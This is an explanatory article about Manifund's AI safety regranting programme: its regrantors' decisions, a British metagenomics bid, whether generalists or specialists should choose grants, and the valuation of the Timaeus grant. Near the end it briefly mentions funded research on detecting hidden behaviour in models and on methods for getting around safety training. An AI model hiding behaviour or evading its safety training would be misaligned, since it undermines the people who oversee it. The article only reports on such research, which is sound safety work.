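Between July 2025 and April 2026, Becker granted about $350,000 to six projects. By then he was working as an AI researcher at METR. He had helped develop its time horizon measure, which rates an AI system by the length of task it can complete with a given probability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. He had also co-led an experiment in which 16 experienced software developers took 19 percent longer to finish their work when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. METR's *Joel Becker* page now lists him as a former employee.

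Becker's reasons for making grants changed with his job. He gave $71,700 to AI Digest, which makes interactive demonstrations of what AI can do. One of them, the Agent Village, gives AI agents open-ended tasks. Becker wrote on Manifund that, "per my own work", he was excited about tests that escaped the limits of ordinary benchmarks, whose tasks are self-contained and easy for a computer to score. In 2023 he had tried to avoid choosing between research approaches, but now he was funding the approach his own research favoured.

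The change is clearest in Becker's support for Sean Peters, an Australian software engineer. Becker gave Peters $32,000 to move into AI safety, then $41,000 to study how well AI systems could carry out cyberattacks. Peters and a colleague applied METR's time horizon method to hacking, and ten security professionals took part so that the pair could compare the models with people. Peters went over budget and covered part of the cost himself. His new organisation, Lyptus Research, asked for $100,000 in *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* to keep a team of three going for two months.

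Becker thought the study's estimates of human working time were reasonable, which he said was rarer than people might think. He also found its write-up honest and preferred the study to similar work by the UK's AI Security Institute. But he expected the newest models to solve all of its tasks, so he wanted Lyptus to build much harder ones and to use AI more in building them. He told Peters that the request was too small and that a discussion of future funding should start at around $500,000. Becker gave the full $100,000 and then the last $50,000 in his budget.

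He said that colleagues, especially Nate Rush, had heavily influenced this view. After talking to Rush again, he became less sure that Lyptus should focus on harder hacking tasks and left the choice to Peters. Chen praised the grant as "active, expert-led, fast grantmaking".

Including the two earlier grants, Peters's work received $223,000, nearly two-thirds of what Becker gave away in this period. Becker could see both the quality of the study and its main weakness, which he probably could not have done in 2023. But Peters was extending research that Becker had helped to create, and a grantmaker may easily overrate such work. Becker's colleagues at METR were likely to share this bias, so their advice would do little to correct it.

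### Kleinwaks and the October deadline

Kleinwaks studied physics and then mechanical engineering. During the COVID-19 pandemic she volunteered for 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that campaigned for trials in which volunteers agree to be infected so that researchers can test vaccines faster. In *Gavriel Kleinwaks*, a profile for the Roots of Progress Institute, she says this became a full-time job on policy to prevent infectious disease, particularly through cleaner indoor air.

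As a regrantor, Kleinwaks looked specifically for biosecurity projects because she felt better able to judge them than AI projects, and because she worried that biosecurity had fewer sources of quick funding. This left her with few options, since almost every biosecurity project she knew of needed more money than she had, including the only other one on Manifund that was explicitly about biosecurity.

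The project she chose took up $41,700 of her $50,000. Miti Saksena, a doctor who had worked on COVID vaccines, wanted to spend three months helping Convergent Research, which sets up focused research organisations. These are independent teams, typically with tens of millions of dollars, that each tackle one scientific or technical problem. Convergent wanted one in Britain for metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect a disease nobody was looking for. Saksena would interview hospital doctors about what such a test needed to do and advise on trials of far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that disinfects air.

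A British government funding competition closed on October 23. Another funder, Lightspeed Grants, had offered decisions within 14 days but took three weeks to reject Saksena. Kleinwaks spoke to Saksena and to Convergent's Aleš Flidr, and decided to provide all the funding so that Saksena would not lose time looking for other work. Kleinwaks thought there was a good chance of winning government support cheaply, and that the findings would be useful even if the bid failed.

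Chen asked why Convergent was not paying, since it seemed well funded and would benefit most. Flidr had estimated that Saksena's work would raise the chance of getting the money by 10 to 20 percentage points. Chen took the lower figure, assumed that the new organisation would raise $10 million, and gave the funder a tenth of the credit:

10% better chance × $10 million × 10% of the credit = $100,000

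He asked whether Convergent or the new organisation would promise to pay $100,000 into Kleinwaks's regranting budget if the bid succeeded. Saksena replied that Convergent's money was tied to specific purposes, that it had no British entity to employ her, and that as an independent researcher she could publish her results. Chen accepted this and approved the grant.

Chen calculated that the grant would have been worthwhile even if it had raised the bid's chance of success by only a little over 4 percentage points. But the calculation relied on an estimate from Flidr, whose organisation wanted the work done. Chen also counted money raised rather than any benefit to health, and the government would presumably have given the same money to another applicant if the bid had lost.

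### Becker's criticism and the result

Becker, who disclosed a major conflict of interest involving Saksena, told Kleinwaks that her rationale was clear but had almost nothing negative in it. He suggested that she at least explain why other biosecurity projects had fallen short. She had mentioned that the work was a lot for one person, but she agreed that the note was too "nice" and that she had wanted to sound confident once she had decided.

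Her reply was much more critical of the project. One person, who was also dealing with immigration, had to complete the whole list by October with nobody to take over if she fell behind, and this had given Kleinwaks "serious pause." Kleinwaks accepted the risk because she saw the grant as hits-based giving and already trusted the people involved. She said the application would have been stronger if Convergent had offered a second person or a plan for handing over the work. The public learned how serious her doubts were only because of Becker's comment.

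Saksena later posted a final report on her project. She also reported that the metagenomics proposal was one of 12 chosen from over 250 applications. The only metagenomics proposal in the shortlist from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) came from a London hospital trust, Guy's and St Thomas', working with the sequencing company Oxford Nanopore. DSIT's *Research Ventures Catalyst* (2024) describes an automated test to guide early treatment and help watch for pandemics. It does not mention Saksena or Convergent, but this is almost certainly the proposal she meant.

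Each shortlisted team received up to £100,000 to develop its plans. In February 2025 DSIT announced that three of the 12 had won a total of £37.9 million. One winner, Bind Research, was a focused research organisation, but it works on drugs that target disordered proteins. Saksena's work may well have helped the metagenomics proposal reach the shortlist, but the proposal did not win the large government grant that had made the project so attractive to Kleinwaks and Chen. Convergent had also intended to enter it in a second British competition, and it is unclear what came of that.

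### Good Ancestors Policy

Kleinwaks almost certainly also wrote the Manifund rationale for another grant, $5,000 to Good Ancestors Policy, since its author had worked on a strep vaccine project, had already funded one speculative policy project, and was spending the last of a regranting budget. Counting this grant, about $3,300 of her $50,000 is left, and she does not seem to have said publicly where it went.

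This time she was outside her field, so she relied partly on Becker and said she agreed with everything he had written about the group. She also argued that most donors live in Britain or the United States and so probably undervalue policy work in Australia, where fewer people can make a difference and other countries sometimes copy the results. Her example was plain tobacco packaging, which began in Australia and has since spread to more than 20 countries. She had heard this from Chelsea Liang, a friend and colleague who had worked at Good Ancestors, and she disclosed the connection.

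Kleinwaks's main worry was that the group might close anyway, in which case $5,000 would achieve almost nothing. She also wondered whether she was putting too much of her budget into speculative projects. Sadler did find more support, and his later proposal for policies against global catastrophes raised $65,000 in a 2024 Manifund grants round. The two regrants may have helped him keep going, though Kleinwaks's was hardly an independent endorsement of Becker's.

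Kleinwaks remained careful not to overstate her knowledge, even in her own field. When Chen shared her essay *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere?* and called her "approximately the world expert" on deploying the technology, she added a correction that she was mostly bringing together what others had told her. She has since become a fellow in the US Senate, working on science, health and technology policy. She made no grants in Manifund's 2025–26 cycle.

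## Whether generalists or specialists should choose the grants

Abramovitch, Becker and Kleinwaks had to work around gaps in technical knowledge that an AI safety researcher would not have had, so Manifund needs a reason for giving budgets to outsiders instead of researchers.

### The case for part-time grantmakers

In its 2026 fundraising appeal, Manifund argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Most people with good contacts know of a few promising opportunities and will fund those first. A professional who gives away many millions has already funded the best projects they know about.

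Large funders agree that they are short of time. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity work writes that staff time is the main limit on that work. Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A small project may go unfunded because nobody there had time to read about it, and then even a mediocre judge of research could improve on the outcome. But Coefficient has become faster. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its investigator, and a $10 million grant to bring mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. Manifund's advantage in speed is therefore probably smaller than in 2023, except for very small grants.

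Manifund also argued that any one grantmaker's view is limited by contacts, location and expertise, so more grantmakers will notice more opportunities. A foundation that wants to grow has to hire, train and manage people it trusts, whereas Manifund can find another regrantor or increase the budget of one who has done well. A small budget also lets a newcomer learn. Manifund gives only one example, Becker, who became a regrantor in 2023 and joined METR two years later. He was already an experienced empirical researcher, so regranting may have had little to do with his new job.

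Most of these are arguments for having more grantmakers, and they apply equally well to AI researchers who have never made a grant, including the argument about a grantmaker's first $100,000. The case for outsiders is that they know different people and that their grantmaking doesn't take time away from safety research. But Manifund's own pitch to donors favors experts. Manifund (2025) recommended regranting to people who earn to give, worry about AI and don't know the field well, because they could leave the decisions to an expert. Abramovitch nearly fit that description in 2023, and Manifund had made him a regrantor.

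### What a regrantor needs to know

In 2025 Manifund looked for regrantors with good taste in projects and people, at least five hours a month to spend, contacts that extended its coverage, and no easy access to other money. Manifund (2026) shortened the list to taste, deal flow and hustle, and asked for at least one of them. Only taste seems to require technical knowledge, since deal flow requires contacts and hustle requires energy. Manifund thinks a regrantor can partly get around that requirement by funding people rather than projects, as investors in very young companies do, so it wants more investors as regrantors. It also praised Abramovitch for his "impressive amount of hustle."

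One objection to generalists choosing grants is that judging a researcher involves judging the research. An articulate person with a bad idea can impress a generalist in an interview. Abramovitch often relied on a specialist's opinion, as he did with Neel Nanda's recommendation of Bloom. This is sensible, but it works only if a specialist has already looked at the project, and then the generalist adds money and speed more than judgement. Otherwise, the generalist has only a personal impression to rely on.

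A specialist's job can give them both good judgment about grants and contact with people to fund. Evan Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, who later headed Timaeus, in a training programme for safety researchers. Richardson called this the ideal use of regranting, because donors could see that Hubinger was an expert but lacked his knowledge of Hoogland.

Manifund has also become more interested in recruiting professional grantmakers. In 2025 it mostly avoided inviting them, because they could already direct money elsewhere, though it acknowledged that grantmaking may improve with practice. In 2026 it wanted to invite staff from Coefficient and other funders, who come across projects that are too small or too unusual for their employers. It also said many of its best regrantors had been employees of AI companies. Coefficient has moved decisions closer to the grantmakers with the most context.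 This favours whoever knows a case best, whether that is a generalist who has investigated it thoroughly or a researcher in the field.

### Teams, networks and diminishing returns

Ozzie Gooen had served on the Long-Term Future Fund and seen the Future Fund's regranting. In the comments on Manifund's launch post, he welcomed the programme but said he made his best grants in a team. He suggested that a regrantor might lead a small group, and that Manifund should employ someone to investigate applicants for all the regrantors, check how earlier grants had gone and keep a list of experts. This would help non-specialists most, since they would not each have to find their own expert.

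Chen was open to both ideas but thought that for grants under about $20,000, speed was probably worth more than collaboration. He also wondered what a regrantor would do besides scout for opportunities if somebody else did the investigating. But Manifund mainly wanted people like Becker to scout, and dividing the work that way would have been reasonable. In practice, regrantors got some of the benefit of a team by reading one another's public notes.

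Another commenter argued that the 2023 regrantors were too alike. He wrote that the point of having many grantmakers is to explore, and that people who know the same people will find the same projects. He wanted more regrantors from Africa, Latin America and Asia, more from the humanities, and perhaps a sceptic to fund criticism of the movement's ideas. Abramovitch replied that what mattered was whether regrantors knew of different opportunities and thought differently about the long-run future, and that Manifund had done a decent job of this. Another reader pointed out that new organisations nearly always recruit people they know.

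The critic seems to have been largely right. Three of the 2023 regrantors funded Apollo and four funded Timaeus. Specialists have overlapped in later years too. In March 2026, four of them each gave $10,000 to Transluce, which builds tools for overseeing AI. Several people can have good reasons to fund the same project, but shared grants are weak evidence that each regrantor brings in new projects. Becker's grants to Long, Zhonghao He and Alexa Pan are better evidence, because he prompted all three to ask for money.

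Becker expected each regrantor's returns to diminish quickly, which fits Manifund's claim about the first $100,000. One person hears about only so many good projects and funds the best of them early, so the natural response is to add regrantors instead of enlarging budgets. Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026 would do both, but proven regrantors would start with $200,000, well past the amount for which the argument is strongest.

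### The dispute over Weinberg's budget

Rachel Weinberg's $50,000 was the hardest to justify by expertise. An anonymous commenter on the launch post objected that she was young, had no grantmaking record and was the girlfriend of Manifold's founder, and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Several readers thought the comment needlessly harsh, though some of them shared the concern.

Chen replied that he and Weinberg had married the month before. He had first hired her on a six-week contract to build a site for a round of forecasting grants. Before hiring her, he had consulted the charity's advisers and the blogger Scott Alexander, who ran the round, about her job but not about her grant budget. Weinberg said that she and Chen had told their main donor about the budget in advance. Chen invited readers to judge her code and her first two grants for themselves.

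One commenter thought $10,000 would have been enough for Weinberg and Chen to test the site as regrantors, and that people can be rigorous even with imaginary money. Chen said $10,000 pays for one or two months of somebody's work, so it amounts to a single grant. A reader with grantmaking experience added that applicants behave differently when the money isn't real. Weinberg argued her $50,000 would otherwise have sat in a bank account. This was true for the moment, but Manifund could have added it to another regrantor's budget, and Chen thought she might pass some of it on.

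One reader who was not fully satisfied still thought only the donor had standing to object. The donor's knowledge of the conflict of interest answers much of the complaint about it, but doesn't show whether Weinberg could choose grants well. The best evidence that she could is her early support for Timaeus, though others made the same choice.

### Six successes

Manifund's 2026 appeal named six successes, one of which combined separate grants to Bloom and to Neuronpedia.

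| Recipient | Regrantors | Specialist's part | Other money at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 from Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Weinberg and Abramovitch | Hubinger was the main funder | None secured, two applications pending |
| Robert Long | $7,200 from Becker | None among the regrantors | Other donors gave the rest of $12,000 |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 from Abramovitch | Nanda endorsed him | A private donor soon gave $25,000 |
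| Neuronpedia | $2,500 from Chen | None that Manifund mentions | None |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 from Dan Hendrycks | Hendrycks is a specialist | None that Manifund mentions |
| ChinaTalk | About $38,000 from Becker and Hubinger | Hubinger contributed | No outside funding |
| Apollo Research | About $335,000 from Tristan Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch | Hume and Hubinger gave nearly all of it | About $2 million from large funders |

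Abramovitch, Becker and Chen gave about $72,000 of the roughly $740,000 in the table, or a tenth. Including Weinberg's part of the Timaeus money would raise the share somewhat. Specialists therefore made most of the grants that Manifund is proudest of, measured by value. The non-specialists' share is larger if one counts decisions instead, because they led on Long, Bloom, Neuronpedia and ChinaTalk, all small grants to people with little other support.

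Neuronpedia, the most surprising of these, was a game about AI safety when Chen gave Johnny Lin $2,500 for it. Lin later dropped the game and built tools for interpretability research that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use. Bloom used his grant to release SAE Lens, a software library for the same field, and he and Lin ended up working together. Chen had backed the right person in Lin, but he could not have chosen the project for the value of its tools, because the tools did not yet exist.

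Apollo is the weakest example for either side. Manifund admits that the grant is less exciting than some of the others, because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Abramovitch supplied 3 percent of the regrantors' money. Hume, an Anthropic employee, wrote that work by Apollo's founders had contributed significantly to Anthropic's interpretability research, a kind of judgement Abramovitch could not offer.

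The WMDP benchmark uses about 3,600 questions to test whether a model has knowledge that would help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. Hendrycks's money paid the consultants who helped write it, and it is now a standard test for researchers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from models. An outsider with $50,000 could not have made this grant and would have struggled to assess the plan.

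Manifund chose these examples while asking for donations. It had the AI model Claude rank its past grants and used the top five and the eighth. It argued that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of the whole programme. That is a fair argument about the programme's total return if the successes are large enough, but comparing outsiders with specialists would require knowing how the rest of each group's grants turned out. Most of the projects on Manifund's dashboard have no published assessment.

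### What the $143,000 for Timaeus was worth

Manifund's boldest claim concerns Timaeus. In June 2026 the group merged into Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research, which soon received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a start-up and its donors as if they had bought shares. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credited it with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and compared the two sums:

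$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

$143,200 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

The regrantors' stake would therefore be worth more than the $5.2 million that the whole programme had given away. Manifund says it treats all donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself each year, so a round 53 times as large implies a valuation 53 times as high.

The calculation leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept about half their original share (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and the $7.6 million would fall to $3.9 million.

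Part of the $160 million is also conditional. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Counting only the base grant, the multiple is 36 and the stake is worth about $5.2 million before dilution, almost exactly what the programme had cost. After dilution, the stake is worth $2.6 million.

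On the other hand, 20 percent may be too little credit. Resolution names seven founders, four from Timaeus and three from the UK's AI Security Institute. A half share would put the stake at $19 million before dilution. But Coefficient describes Resolution as led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the institute, and Coefficient may have made the grant largely because of him. Reasonable assumptions give anything from $2.6 million to $19 million.

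Even a reliable figure would measure only how much money Timaeus's successor raised. A company's share price reflects the profits its investors hope to receive, whereas Resolution's grant reflects one funder's belief that the research will be useful. The organisation has yet to turn that money into results, and Coefficient could have spent it on other safety work. A regrantor judged this way would do well by predicting what Coefficient will want to fund in three years. Forecasters and traders may be good at that, but it is a different skill from recognising good research.

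A return on investment also doesn't measure what difference the investment made. An investor who buys shares earns the same profit whether or not somebody else would have bought them. Hoogland's team had no other money when it applied to Manifund, but it had asked two other funders, and one of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave $455,000 a few months later. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway. Hoogland says that Manifund's money let the team start months earlier, and he is "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support helped with later applications. Starting a new line of research several months earlier could be well worth $143,000, but that is a much smaller claim than a 53-fold return.

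Timaeus has published many papers, and Richardson thought its approach had proved worth pursuing, although he said he could not judge it well himself. Timaeus later sought $670,000 for another project on Manifund and received $80,680. In Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*, the team reported that one of its four planned studies had led to two papers and a continuing line of research, and that another had contributed to a different paper. The team had not built the planned detector for hidden behaviour in models or carried out its study of a method for getting around safety training. Grants from the UK's AI Security Institute, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund covered the rest of the team's costs, so Manifund's donors deserve only part of the credit for these results.

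The grant is mainly evidence for specialists, whatever it was worth. Abramovitch gave $10,000, or 7 percent of the funding, and the same share of the $7.6 million would be about $530,000. His grant took the total past $125,000, so at least $115,000 had already come in. Weinberg may have mattered more than her share of the money. According to Manifund's newsletter, she liked the project and offered to add 10 percent to what others gave, and Hubinger took up the offer. Manifund has more recently said that Hubinger gave first and that Weinberg and Kidd followed because of his endorsement. The newsletter is probably more reliable about the order, since Chen wrote it within weeks of the events. Even so, Hubinger knew Hoogland's work and provided most of the money.

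### Grants that Manifund thought a poor fit

Richardson's 2025 review also listed three grants that were less suitable for regranting, none of them made by the outsiders of 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group, for a benchmark whose details were confidential. Richardson worried the benchmark might help companies make AI more capable, and noted that Epoch already had large funders. Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a publication set up by the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. Richardson liked the publication but thought donors could support Hendrycks's own projects directly. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that studies AI risk management. Richardson feared its inexperienced leaders were expanding too quickly, but Gleave stood by the grant because SaferAI was one of very few effective policy groups in the European Union and could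 not take Open Philanthropy's money.

Chen added that these were not necessarily bad grants, but that they were large sums from single, very busy regrantors to organisations that already had plenty of money, so they did little beyond what another funder could have done. Hendrycks disputed the choice of AI Frontiers, which had been running for only two weeks. He said the WMDP grant had similar characteristics and was old enough to judge. Manifund later put that grant on its list of successes.

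The three grants came to $550,000, more than five times what Abramovitch gave away in 2023. Part of the difference comes from the budgets that Manifund and its donor gave the regrantors. Most of the outsiders started with $50,000 and could not have made a $200,000 grant, so the difference does not show that they chose better.
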